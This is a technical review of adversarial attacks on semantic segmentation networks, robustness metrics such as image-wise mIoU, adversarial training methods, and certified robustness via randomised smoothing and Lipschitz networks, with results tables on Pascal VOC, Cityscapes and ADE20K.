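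The short runs are understandable because longer attacks take much more computation. SEA computes about 900 gradients per image, compared with 60 for three attacks of 20 steps. At the speed Rony and colleagues measured for DeepLabV3+ on full-size Cityscapes images, SEA would take about 41 hours to test one model on the 500 validation images, while the three short attacks would take less than 3 hours. The longer test is practical for studies of a few models, and Matyasko and colleagues used 300 steps for each of the six losses in their 2026 comparison.

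## 2023 and 2024: Ten attacks on 22 models, and the small objects that the usual metric hid

Segmentation models published as robust had lost little of their performance on clean images, unlike robust image classifiers. Halmosi and colleagues suspected that they did so because they weren't robust at all, and that weak tests had hidden this. They ran ten attacks on 22 adversarially trained models at a radius of 8/255 and kept the most damaging result for each image. Halmosi and Jelasity posted a first version in June 2023, and the full study appeared at ECCV in 2024.

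### The ten attacks

Eight of the ten attacks already existed. Four come from the 2023 version of SEA, and the other four are ALMA prox, PDPGD, and DAG with two step sizes. The last four don't keep to a fixed radius, so Halmosi and colleagues reduced their perturbations to 8/255 afterwards. On Pascal VOC, these four attacks also ignored background pixels, which makes them look weaker whenever the score includes the background.

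The two new attacks, PAdam-CE and PAdam-Cos, replace PGD's signed steps with those of Adam, an optimiser more often used to train networks. Adam keeps two running averages for each colour value, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Halmosi and colleagues chose a variant called AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far, written v_max here. The image then changes by

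x′ ← Π(x′ + α · m/√v_max)

with α = 2/255, for 200 steps. If a colour value's gradient stays the same, the value moves by about α per step, as in PGD. If the gradient alternates between +1 and −1, PGD moves the value back and forth by the full α. In PAdam the average m nearly cancels out, and with the usual β₁ of 0.9 the value moves by only about 5% of α. This should reduce the oscillation that lets flipped pixels revert.

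PAdam-CE uses these steps to raise the average cross-entropy. PAdam-Cos lowers the cosine between the scores and the correct labels, which for an image of N pixels is

Σ u_{i,y_i} / (√N · ‖u‖)

Here u_{i,y_i} is the correct class's score at pixel i, and ‖u‖ is the length of the vector of all the scores in the image. PAdam-Cos uses the cosine itself as the loss, whereas CosPGD uses a cosine only to weight the cross-entropy. The numerator weights the correct class's score equally at every pixel, so a pixel that the model classifies correctly with near certainty still influences the perturbation, although its cross-entropy gradient is almost zero. Pixels that have already been flipped also still influence it, so the attack does not concentrate on the pixels it has yet to flip.

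### The models and the test

Four of the 22 models are the published DDC-AT networks, a PSPNet and a DeepLabv3 for each of Pascal VOC and Cityscapes. Eight more use the same architectures and datasets but were trained with three-step PGD. Xu and colleagues had published four of these, trained on half clean and half attacked images, and Halmosi and colleagues trained the other four on attacked images only. Another eight were trained with SegPGD, again four on mixed batches and four on attacked images only. Gu and colleagues had not released their SegPGD models, so Halmosi and colleagues trained all eight with the published code. The last two are UPerNets from Croce and colleagues, one with the tiny and one with the small version of ConvNeXt, a convolutional backbone. Both were trained only on attacked images. Another six ordinary models served for comparison.

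In earlier evaluations of these models, Xu and colleagues and Gu and colleagues cut each image into overlapping tiles, attacked the tiles, and averaged the predictions where the tiles overlapped. On clean images they also averaged each prediction with the one for the mirrored image, which raised the clean scores further. Halmosi and colleagues attacked whole images without averaging predictions. Under their procedure, the ordinary PSPNet scored 68.87% mIoU on Pascal VOC, compared with the 76.9% reported by Xu and colleagues. Halmosi and colleagues reproduced the published values when they used the original procedures.

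For pixel accuracy, the most damaging attack on an image is the one that leaves the fewest correct pixels. For mIoU, Halmosi and colleagues chose the attack that gave the lowest mIoU on that image. The final version of SEA instead searches for the combination of attacks that lowers mIoU most over the whole test set. Halmosi and colleagues did not do this, so their robust mIoU figures may be slightly too high.

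### Half-clean training gave no robustness

The table gives results on Pascal VOC, with the clean score before the slash and the score under the ten attacks after it. Image-wise mIoU averages the overlaps computed on each image.

| Model | Training images | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ordinary | Clean | 91.85 / 0.00 | 68.87 / 0.00 | 70.70 / 0.00 |
| PSPNet, DDC-AT | Half attacked | 91.42 / 0.00 | 67.53 / 0.00 | 69.32 / 0.00 |
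| PSPNet, PGD | Half attacked | 91.23 / 0.51 | 66.73 / 0.06 | 68.46 / 0.12 |
| PSPNet, SegPGD | Half attacked | 88.19 / 0.19 | 51.59 / 0.02 | 55.76 / 0.05 |
| PSPNet, PGD | All attacked | 79.26 / 39.25 | 24.31 / 5.37 | 37.01 / 11.35 |
| PSPNet, SegPGD | All attacked | 79.12 / 46.15 | 23.27 / 5.88 | 36.10 / 13.31 |
| UPerNet, tiny | All attacked | 92.75 / 71.84 | 72.09 / 32.79 | 74.07 / 13.20 |
| UPerNet, small | All attacked | 93.10 / 70.57 | 73.53 / 32.66 | 75.11 / 12.89 |

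No model trained on half-clean batches kept more than 0.51% pixel accuracy on either dataset. The searches for the smallest perturbation gave consistent results. Before Halmosi and colleagues cut the perturbations back to the radius, the attacks defeated the half-clean models at about 0.5/255 and the ordinary models at about 0.25/255, both less than one step of 8-bit colour. Some of the models trained only on attacked images kept part of their robustness up to about 16/255.

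The SegPGD result applies to retrained models, which may differ from the originals. On Pascal VOC, the retrained half-clean PSPNet has a clean mIoU 17 points below the ordinary network's, whereas Gu and colleagues reported a loss of only one or two points. This concern doesn't apply to the DDC-AT and half-clean PGD networks, which are the ones Xu and colleagues published.

Even a simple loss was enough to break the half-clean models. On Cityscapes, PAdam-CE reduced the DDC-AT PSPNet to 1.57% mIoU using plain cross-entropy, which stalls in PGD. Gu and colleagues had measured 12.97% after 100 steps of PGD with the same loss. Their tiled evaluation may explain part of the difference, and PAdam-CE ran for twice as many steps, but the optimiser probably matters a good deal on these models.

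Researchers still train and test in the way that this study criticised. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combine the loss on clean images with the loss on attacked ones, and test the resulting models with the Carlini-Wagner attack and with 10 and 20 steps of PGD. Their best DeepLabv3 on Pascal VOC keeps 71.49% mIoU on clean images, 39.88% under 10 steps of PGD and 26.59% under 20. Doubling the steps removes a third of the remaining score, so a longer attack would very likely lower it further. There is reason to doubt that much would be left, because the earlier half-clean models collapsed.

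### What fully adversarial training kept

Training only on attacked images gave PSPNet and DeepLabv3 some robustness but greatly reduced their performance on clean images. SegPGD training cut PSPNet's clean mIoU from 68.87% to 23.27% on Pascal VOC and from 66.28% to 31.19% on Cityscapes. Under attack, the Cityscapes model kept 20.29% mIoU and 69.84% pixel accuracy, compared with 16.37% and 51.45% after plain PGD training.

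These networks fit the suspicion that robustness has to lower clean performance, but the UPerNets fit it less well. They also trained only on attacked images, yet the tiny one lost just 0.4 points of clean mIoU compared with an ordinary UPerNet and classified 71.84% of pixels correctly under all ten attacks. Croce and colleagues had measured 71.2% on their robust UPerNet at this radius using only the four losses of SEA. Image sizes and cropping differ, but the six additional attacks evidently made little difference to pixel accuracy. The criticism of the UPerNets therefore depends mainly on how one scores the attacked images.

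### The background

In the Pascal VOC validation set, 74% of the pixels are background. A model that labelled every pixel as background would have 74% pixel accuracy under any attack, more than any of the 22 models on this dataset. Its mIoU would be only about 3.5%, because background is one of 21 classes and the other 20 would score zero.

The PSPNet trained on SegPGD examples learned mostly to classify background pixels correctly, even under attack, which is how it can keep 46.15% pixel accuracy with only 5.88% mIoU. When Halmosi and colleagues left out the background pixels, its accuracy was 38.46% on clean images and 9.06% under attack. The effect is weaker on the UPerNets, where the tiny model classifies 52.99% of object pixels correctly under attack and the small one 55.50%.

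Leaving out the background can also raise the score. The tiny UPerNet's robust mIoU rises from 32.79% to 43.14%, because mIoU no longer counts the background pixels where the attack made the model predict objects. Including or excluding the background can therefore change a robust score by ten points or more in either direction, depending on the model and the measure. The choice hardly matters on Cityscapes, because unlabelled pixels are left out of both training and testing.

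### No attack was the strongest everywhere

Halmosi and colleagues published the result of each attack for DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes. The table gives image-wise mIoU. "Half" and "all" refer to the share of training images that were attacked.

| Attack | Ordinary | DDC-AT | PGD, half | PGD, all | SegPGD, half | SegPGD, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.18 | 49.63 | 48.28 | 33.37 | 45.91 | 32.68 |
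| PAdam-CE | 1.39 | 1.09 | 0.31 | 20.66 | 0.85 | 23.11 |
| PAdam-Cos | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 22.58 | 0.43 | 25.40 |
| SEA, Jensen-Shannon | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 17.15 | 1.12 | 25.14 |
| SEA, masked cross-entropy | 1.51 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 18.13 | 0.79 | 26.23 |
| SEA, masked spherical | 1.53 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 20.95 | 0.83 | 28.41 |
| SEA, SegPGD's loss | 1.73 | 2.81 | 1.20 | 17.74 | 2.43 | 25.48 |
| ALMA prox | 1.87 | 1.35 | 1.73 | 30.86 | 1.37 | 30.53 |
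| DAG, step 0.001 | 5.48 | 45.29 | 35.25 | 33.51 | 27.67 | 32.80 |
| DAG, step 0.003 | 1.04 | 20.80 | 13.24 | 33.51 | 9.31 | 32.80 |
| PDPGD | 1.48 | 11.22 | 9.88 | 32.34 | 1.75 | 31.87 |
| All ten | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 15.86 | 0.00 | 21.82 |

PAdam-Cos is the strongest attack on the ordinary and half-clean models. Against the model trained only on PGD examples, the Jensen-Shannon loss is the strongest, and PAdam-Cos leaves the model's score over five points higher. On the model trained only on SegPGD examples, PAdam-CE beats every SEA loss by at least two points, although the SEA losses were meant to replace the cross-entropy loss it uses. DAG with the smaller step barely lowers the DDC-AT model's score, so testing with that attack alone would have made the model look robust.

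Taking the worst result for each image across all ten attacks is often much stronger than using any single attack. The half-clean PGD version of PSPNet on Pascal VOC kept 2.75% pixel accuracy under the strongest single attack and 0.51% under all ten. The difference is smaller for the tiny UPerNet, which kept 73.33% under SegPGD's loss alone and 71.84% under the full set.

Some of the ten attacks added very little, although Halmosi and colleagues conclude that every attack contributes. In their results for twelve models, PDPGD and both versions of DAG were each the most damaging attack on at most 1% of the images for any model, and ALMA prox reached 4.5% at most. PAdam-CE was the most damaging on 66.6% of the images for the Cityscapes PSPNet trained only on SegPGD examples, while the Jensen-Shannon loss led on the tiny UPerNet with 45.8%. The two PAdam attacks and the SEA losses alone would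 probably give nearly the same bounds for the more robust models. The Tsallis attack of Matyasko and colleagues is more recent than all ten and might lower the remaining figures a little more.

### How a small object disappears from the score

The usual mIoU adds up the pixels of a class over the whole test set, so a large object counts for more than a small one. Image-wise mIoU first computes the overlap in each image:

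image-wise mIoU = average over images of [ average over classes of TP/(TP + FP + FN) ]

Here TP, FP and FN are counted for one class in one image.

Suppose a test set has two images of 10,000 pixels each. One shows a large bird of 4,000 pixels, and the other a distant bird of 100 pixels. Under attack, the model still outlines the large bird perfectly but labels the small one as background.

| | Large bird's image | Small bird's image | Both images together |
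|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap for bird | 4,000/4,000 = 100% | 0/100 = 0% | 4,000/4,100 = 97.6% |
| Overlap for background | 6,000/6,000 = 100% | 9,900/10,000 = 99% | 15,900/16,000 = 99.4% |
| Mean | 100% | 49.5% | 98.5% |

The mIoU is 98.5% and pixel accuracy is 99.5%, so by the usual measures the attack has had almost no effect. Image-wise mIoU, however, is 74.8%, the average of 100% and 49.5%.

Under the ten attacks, the tiny UPerNet's image-wise mIoU fell from 74.07% to 13.20%, while its mIoU was still 32.79%. In the other models trained only on attacked images, image-wise mIoU was higher than mIoU. Halmosi and colleagues proposed that the UPerNets have a size bias, meaning that they segment large objects better at the expense of small ones. For example, in two attacked pictures of birds, the small birds disappear completely from the predicted maps, while much of the large bird remains,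 especially in the tiny UPerNet's map.

### Is image-wise mIoU the right standard?

One good reason to score images one at a time is that an attacker alters a single photograph, and the damage to it does not depend on how many pixels of the same class appear elsewhere in a test set. Another is that a driver cares about distant pedestrians as well as near ones. Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023) make a similar case, without any attacks, in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*. When they pooled all the pixels in Cityscapes, DeepLabv3 beat UNet, a network that sees less of the wider scene, by 16 points on trucks. Much of that lead came from large trucks close to the camera. When they averaged the overlap over images instead, the two networks were within one point of each other.

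Image-wise mIoU has its own bias, as Wang and colleagues point out, because it favours classes that appear in many images. On Pascal VOC, the background appears in almost every image. It counts for one twenty-first of mIoU but half of the image-wise score when an image contains one kind of object. That is probably why the PSPNet trained only on SegPGD examples has a robust image-wise mIoU of 13.31% but a robust mIoU of 5.88%. Image-wise mIoU is therefore not always the stricter measure. A model that labelled everything as background would score about 37% on a typical image with one kind of object and 25% on one with two, well above the scores of all 22 models under attack.

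The measure also ranks that PSPNet slightly above the small UPerNet (13.31% against 12.89%), even though under attack the PSPNet classifies 9% of object pixels correctly and the UPerNet more than 55%.

The size of the drop in image-wise mIoU is a more serious problem. With the smaller step, DAG lowers the tiny UPerNet's image-wise mIoU from 74.07% to 20.02%, while pixel accuracy falls only from 92.75% to 92.37% and mIoU from 72.09% to 69.07%. The model loses 61 points of image-wise mIoU under all ten attacks, and DAG alone causes about 54 of them while changing very few pixels.

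Lost objects cannot explain a fall to 20%. If the attack deleted the only object in an image and left the background nearly intact, the image would still score about 45%. If the image had two kinds of object and the attack deleted both, it would score about 30%. A more likely cause is how the metric counts classes that are not in the image. Suppose the model labels five background pixels in the large bird's image as "cow". The cow class then has an overlap of 0/5, and the mean over three classes drops from 100% to 67%, even though the bird and the background are still labeled almost perfectly. The fall could also come from scoring clean and attacked images inconsistently, which the published figures can't rule out.

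Results on clean images also suggest that stray pixels lower the image-wise score. When Halmosi and colleagues left out the background pixels, the ordinary PSPNet's mIoU on Pascal VOC rose from 68.87% to 78.84%, but its image-wise mIoU fell from 70.70% to 43.41%. Most images then contain only one or two classes, so a few pixels mislabelled as an absent class can halve the score. Wang and colleagues avoid this by skipping any class that is missing from the correct map, even if the model predicts it. Under their rule, a DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes scores 80.07% mIoU and 75.26% image-wise. The gap is much wider for the DeepLabv3 of Halmosi and colleagues, which has a smaller backbone, uses half-size images, and scores 66.96% and 51.18%.

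The rule of Wang and colleagues has the opposite fault. If a model predicts a cow in an image that has none, the cow class's score doesn't fall, and the image's score drops only through the pixels taken from other classes. This is too lenient for an attack that fills a street with imaginary pedestrians. Wang and colleagues recommend image-level scores to complement mIoU, not replace it. For most purposes, they prefer to average each class over the images that contain it and then average over classes, so that common classes don't get more weight.

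The size bias remains plausible because the pictures of birds show it, and a model can lose many small objects with little effect on mIoU. But it is unknown how much of the fall from 74.07% to 13.20% comes from this bias. Scoring the same attacked images by both rules would separate vanished objects from stray pixels without new attacks.

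## 2023 to 2026: Training that withstands strong attacks, and guarantees that need no attack

Croce and colleagues used ordinary adversarial training, with PGD attacks and a cross-entropy loss, to train the UPerNets that kept about 70% pixel accuracy under the ten attacks. They trained only on attacked images, used more attack steps than DDC-AT, and started from a backbone that was already robust as an image classifier.

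### What a weak training attack teaches

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the images that the training attack produces. A model can achieve this by becoming robust, or by changing so that the attack's few steps no longer find the harmful perturbations that still exist. Testing the model with a short attack does not show which happened. The DDC-AT PSPNet fits the second description. After training with three attack steps, it did well against a two-step attack but lost almost all of its performance under SEA at a quarter of the training radius.

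Croce and colleagues trained a UPerNet on Pascal VOC at a radius of 4/255, varying the number of attack steps, the length of training and the starting backbone. The table gives pixel accuracy under SEA, with mIoU in brackets. Because an attack with k steps makes each update take about k + 1 times as much compute, the table also compares each run's compute with that of 50 epochs of ordinary training (an epoch is one pass through the training images).

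| Starting backbone | Steps | Epochs | Cost | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 3 | 2.6 (0.1) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 93.4 (77.4) |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 18 | 86.5 (59.6) | 44.1 (16.6) | 4.6 (0.1) | 93.1 (76.3) |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 6 | 86.7 (59.0) | 65.3 (28.2) | 22.0 (4.7) | 91.9 (73.1) |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 36 | 88.6 (64.8) | 71.5 (35.1) | 23.7 (5.1) | 92.8 (75.5) |
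| Robust | 2 | 50 | 3 | 86.7 (60.8) | 50.2 (21.0) | 9.3 (2.4) | 92.9 (75.9) |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 6 | 88.6 (64.9) | 71.7 (34.6) | 28.1 (5.5) | 92.7 (75.2) |

Training an ordinary backbone for 50 epochs with a two-step attack produced practically no robustness. The model's clean accuracy was 93.4%, the same as that of a UPerNet trained without attacks. Two steps of 0.01 could reach the edge of the permitted radius (about 0.016), so the training attack was weak because it computed only two gradients, not because its perturbations were too small.

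The weak attack only partly explains the failure, since training with the same two steps for 300 epochs gave 86.5% accuracy at 4/255. On ImageNet, the large photograph collection used to train classifiers, 50 epochs with two steps are enough to train a robust classifier. Croce and colleagues did not report how the failed UPerNet performs against a two-step attack, so it is unclear whether it learned to resist only weak attacks or none at all.

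More steps help mainly beyond the training radius. Three of the runs score between 86.5% and 86.7% at 4/255, but at 8/255 the run with five steps beats the two with two steps by 15 and 21 points. Training for 50 epochs with five steps also gives much better results at 8/255 than training for 300 epochs with two, and it uses a third of the compute.

### Starting from a robust classifier

The backbone of a segmentation model usually starts as an ImageNet classifier. The ordinary classifier behind these UPerNets gets 80.9% of clean ImageNet images right, but none under attack at 4/255. An adversarially trained version gets 72.7% right on clean images and 49.5% under attack. Croce and colleagues start from the adversarially trained version and call the method PIR-AT, for Pre-trained ImageNet Robust Adversarial Training. The decoder, which turns the backbone's features into a segmentation map,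 starts from random values in both cases.

With five attack steps, 50 epochs of PIR-AT match 300 epochs of training from an ordinary backbone. This comparison leaves out the compute needed for the robust classifier, which Croce and colleagues had trained for an earlier paper and made public. That classifier is a considerable head start, since 50 epochs on the 8,498 training images of Pascal VOC amount to about 425,000 images, a third of a single pass through ImageNet.

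PIR-AT also gave PSPNet some robustness. At 8/255, a PSPNet trained this way kept 50.6% pixel accuracy and 11.2% mIoU under SEA, while the DDC-AT version fell to zero on both. The PIR-AT model's clean mIoU was 68.9%, seven points below the DDC-AT model's. Croce and colleagues changed the backbone, the number of steps, the radius and the share of attacked images together, so the comparison does not show which mattered most.

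On ADE20K, with its 151 classes including background, they obtained what they believe are the first robust models.

| Model | Starting backbone | Steps | Epochs | 4/255 | 8/255 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet | Ordinary | 2 | 128 | 0.4 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 73.4 (36.4) |
| UPerNet | Robust | 2 | 128 | 45.9 (15.1) | 5.9 (1.9) | 72.0 (34.7) |
| UPerNet | Ordinary | 5 | 128 | 52.2 (12.8) | 24.6 (3.3) | 68.0 (26.1) |
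| UPerNet | Robust | 5 | 32 | 56.2 (13.7) | 30.6 (5.0) | 68.8 (25.2) |
| UPerNet | Robust | 5 | 128 | 55.5 (17.2) | 26.4 (4.9) | 70.5 (31.7) |
| Segmenter | Ordinary | 5 | 128 | 49.0 (11.1) | 25.1 (3.1) | 67.7 (26.8) |
| Segmenter | Robust | 5 | 32 | 55.5 (14.2) | 34.2 (5.3) | 68.1 (26.0) |
| Segmenter | Robust | 5 | 128 | 55.3 (14.9) | 33.3 (5.3) | 69.1 (28.7) |

For both architectures, training for 32 epochs from a robust backbone gives better robustness than training for 128 from an ordinary one. But a robust backbone does not make up for a weak training attack, since training with a two-step attack leaves only 5.9% accuracy at 8/255. Robust training also lowers clean mIoU on this dataset. An ordinary UPerNet reaches 41.1%, over nine points above the best robust one. At 8/255 no model keeps more than 5.3% mIoU, which is too little to be very useful. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* likewise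 concludes from published results that segmentation models remain far from reliable under attack.

### Why cross-entropy remained the training loss

Cross-entropy gives large gradients to misclassified pixels. This hinders an attack but helps training, which has to correct those pixels. For a two-class pixel with a true-class probability of 0.01, the gradient is about 43 times as large under cross-entropy as under the Jensen-Shannon loss. Under the masked loss the gradient is zero, so a model trained on that loss would learn only from pixels it already classifies correctly.

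That explains the choice of loss for updating the model. The attack inside training could still use a different loss, but this brings little improvement, probably because the radius is small. At 4/255, a partly robust model still classifies most pixels correctly, so there are few flipped pixels to dominate the gradient. On the robust UPerNet, Matyasko and colleagues found cross-entropy within 0.2 points of the best Tsallis loss at this radius. Gu and colleagues also gained much less from switching to SegPGD than from adding training steps.

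### EroSeg-AT and other recent methods

Several newer methods still rely on a better training attack. *RP-PGD* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains on clean data plus examples from an attack based on image regions and class prototypes. *FSPGD* (2025) trains on examples that disturb a network's internal features, and reports mIoU equal to or better than that of rival methods. The paper also calls DDC-AT a more advanced defence. The strongest black-box attack in its comparison left a DDC-AT PSPNet with 66.13% mIoU, but white-box attacks had reduced DDC-AT's mIoU to zero years earlier.

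EroSeg-AT, which Song and colleagues published in January 2026, trains on an attack that starts with the pixels the model is least sure of. They had found that attacking only pixels with a confidence of 1 has almost no effect, which fits the vanishing gradient of cross-entropy at such pixels. EroSeg therefore begins with correct pixels whose confidence is below 0.8 and raises this threshold at every step t:

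τ_t = 1 − 0.2 · exp(−0.8t)

The threshold is 0.91 at the first step, 0.98 at the third and 0.999 at the seventh. Low-confidence pixels often lie along the edges of objects, so the damage tends to start there and move inwards. Song and colleagues argue that this deprives the network of the context it uses to correct isolated errors. The formula, however, depends only on confidence, not on position. The loss also weights foreground pixels by 0.7 and background pixels by 0.3. If the attack continues to select only correct pixels, its later steps are nearly the same as masked cross-entropy with these weights.

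Song and colleagues trained PSPNet and DeepLabv3 on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes, and tested them at 8/255 with the Carlini-Wagner attack and with PGD of 10 and 20 steps. Averaged over these tests, models trained with seven steps of EroSeg (EroSeg-AT) kept 34.0% mIoU, compared with an average of 31.5% for four existing methods. The best of those four, RP-PGD training, averaged 32.7%, only 1.3 points below EroSeg-AT. Song and colleagues do not report how much their results vary between training runs, and Xu and colleagues had found standard deviations of 3 to 4 points for similar models.

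This evaluation falls well short of an ensemble attack. None of the three attacks uses a loss designed for segmentation, the longest PGD run has 20 steps, and the paper does not combine the worst results for each image. Song and colleagues ran stronger attacks on Pascal VOC, using SegPGD, CosPGD, RP-PGD and EroSeg itself for up to 50 steps, and EroSeg cut mIoU below 3% within 10 steps. However, they did not test the adversarially trained models with any of these attacks. Even the undefended PSPNet still had 6.24% mIoU on Pascal VOC under their longest PGD run, which suggests that the test is weak.

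EroSeg-AT's training loss also includes clean images, in an unstated ratio, and earlier models trained on half clean images had gained no robustness. EroSeg-AT may be slightly better than its rivals, but its reported scores are poor evidence of its models' robustness.

Robustness may also be limited to the kind of perturbation used in training. *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (2025) generated realistic distortions without gradients. Models trained on gradient-based attacks resisted similar attacks but did much worse on these distortions.

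### Randomised smoothing

Attacks give only an upper bound on robustness. A certificate provides the missing lower bound:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Methods that verify a network layer by layer do not yet scale to realistic segmentation models. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it runs the network without analysing its layers. It runs the network on many copies of the image, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the class predicted most often.

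The guarantee follows from how little a small change to the image affects the collection of noisy copies. Suppose the most frequent class has probability p. If an attacker moves the image by a Euclidean distance r (the square root of the sum of all squared colour changes), the probability of that class cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The class stays the most frequent as long as this is above one half, which is true for any r smaller than

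R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.75, for example, R is 0.17. A perturbation of length 0.1 could lower the class's probability to 0.61, but it could not change the prediction.

### Certifying every pixel at once

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, found that randomized smoothing fails when applied directly to segmentation. If the whole map has to be stable, the certified radius is that of the least stable pixel, so one pixel on the border between two objects can prevent certification.

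The other difficulty is that nobody can compute p exactly, so each certificate rests on a sample and has a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is 0.1% per pixel, a full Cityscapes image with its 2,097,152 pixels could have about 2,100 false certificates. To limit the chance of any error in the image to 0.1%, the simplest correction tests each pixel at an error rate of about one in two billion.

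Their method, SegCertify, solves the first problem by abstaining on unstable pixels:

1. Run the network on 10 noisy copies of the image and note each pixel's most frequent class.
2. Run it on 100 new copies and count how often each pixel gets that class.
3. Test whether the class's true probability exceeds a threshold τ, usually 0.75, with a correction for the number of pixels.
4. Return the class for every pixel that passes, and abstain on the others.

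All certified pixels share the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(τ). A higher threshold gives a larger radius but needs more copies. If the true probability were exactly τ, all n copies would agree with probability τⁿ. That probability first drops below one in two billion at 75 copies for τ = 0.75 and at 419 copies for τ = 0.95. Fischer and colleagues used 100 and 500 copies, respectively.

The certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct, so certified accuracy counts only pixels whose predictions are both. Under the smoothing theorem, an attack within the radius could still lower the predicted class's probability from above 0.75 to just above 0.5. SegCertify might then abstain on that pixel if run on the attacked image, even though the most frequent class would be the same.

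In *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce the harm the noise does to predictions. Their method, DenoiseCertify, cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before passing it to an ordinary segmentation model. The table gives certified accuracy as a percentage, with mIoU in brackets, on 100 images from each dataset. Pascal Context labels the images of Pascal VOC with 59 classes. "Half size" and "quarter size" mean that SegCertify shrinks each noisy copy before segmenting it.

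| Method | Radius | Cityscapes | Abstained | Pascal Context | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify, full size | 0.17 | 88 (59) | 11% | 55 (22) | 22% |
| SegCertify, full size | 0.34 | 34 (6) | 40% | 17 (3) | 41% |
| SegCertify, half size | 0.34 | 86 (54) | 10% | 36 (10) | 21% |
| SegCertify, quarter size | 0.82 | 77 (38) | 20% | 10 (0) | 61% |
| DenoiseCertify | 0.17 | 77 (41) | 24% | 67 (48) | 28% |
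| DenoiseCertify | 0.34 | 65 (28) | 36% | 54 (32) | 40% |
| DenoiseCertify | 0.67 | 47 (15) | 53% | 28 (15) | 62% |

Laousy and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 21 points over earlier methods, but they compared DenoiseCertify only with the full-size version of SegCertify. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which removes much of the noise without extra computation. On Cityscapes, the smaller versions of SegCertify from 2021 certify more pixels than DenoiseCertify, even at a larger radius. On Pascal Context, the diffusion model clearly improves the results.

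Smoothing is slow. SegCertify took 93 seconds for a full-size Cityscapes image and 230 seconds for the quarter-size version with 500 copies, while the plain network took about half a second.

### Certificates from a single run

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, avoid sampling by building a network with a known Lipschitz constant L, so changing the image by a distance r changes the network's output by at most L · r. If a pixel's highest score exceeds its second-highest by m, no perturbation shorter than m/(√2 · L) can change the pixel's predicted class.

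This limit applies to the output as a whole, so all pixels share it, and the squares of the distances needed to flip them add up. If flipping each pixel takes a perturbation of at least 0.001, a perturbation of length 0.1 can flip at most 0.1²/0.001² = 10,000 pixels, less than 1% of a 1,024 by 1,024 image. For a real image, the method finds the bound by sorting the pixels by distance, smallest first, and counting how many fit within the limit.

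On Cityscapes images of that size, the network had a certified accuracy of 81.80% at radius 0.1 and 77.34% at 0.17, in about 0.1 seconds per image. SegCertify, applied to an unconstrained network, reached 83.13% and 84.84% but took about 600 times as long. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of such networks, describes segmentation as a recent application.

A valid certificate can still be weak. Massena and colleagues trained a network to find polyps in endoscopy images, but could guarantee only that a perturbation of length 0.1 would make the network miss at most 61.2% of the polyp pixels.

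### Why these results are not comparable with attack results

SegCertify's 88% on Cityscapes is not directly comparable with the robust UPerNet's 71.7% under SEA, because the two numbers refer to very different perturbations. Certificates limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, while most of the attacks limit the change to each colour value. A full Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million colour values. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 79, more than 450 times the certified radius of 0.17.

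Even the largest radius in the table, 0.82, allows a change of only 0.08/255 if all colour values change equally. That is about a third of the average perturbation ALMA prox used to flip 99% of the pixels on the most vulnerable Cityscapes model it was tested on. However, the certificates cover some perturbations that the attacks cannot use, since a perturbation of length 0.17 can change a single colour value by 43/255.

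Some certificates cover a region of a different shape. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) shape the noise according to how an image's 500 nearest neighbours in the dataset differ from one another. On a face segmentation task, this raised certified accuracy from 26.87% to 84.27% at the same noise setting (σ = 0.5). But the certificate covers only natural variation along at most 500 directions, and an attacker can choose any direction in a space with far more dimensions.

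Attacks give an upper bound on a model's true robustness and certificates give a lower bound, and the two can be compared when they use the same network, images and norm. Massena and colleagues compared them on 500 pet photographs, keeping the worst result for each image from ALMA prox, PDPGD and a third attack. Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack were close at small radii, but the gap widened as the radius grew. Part of the gap exists because the certificate allows for changes in the output that no real perturbation could cause. Weak attacks may explain the rest, since ALMA prox had already done badly against a robust UPerNet.
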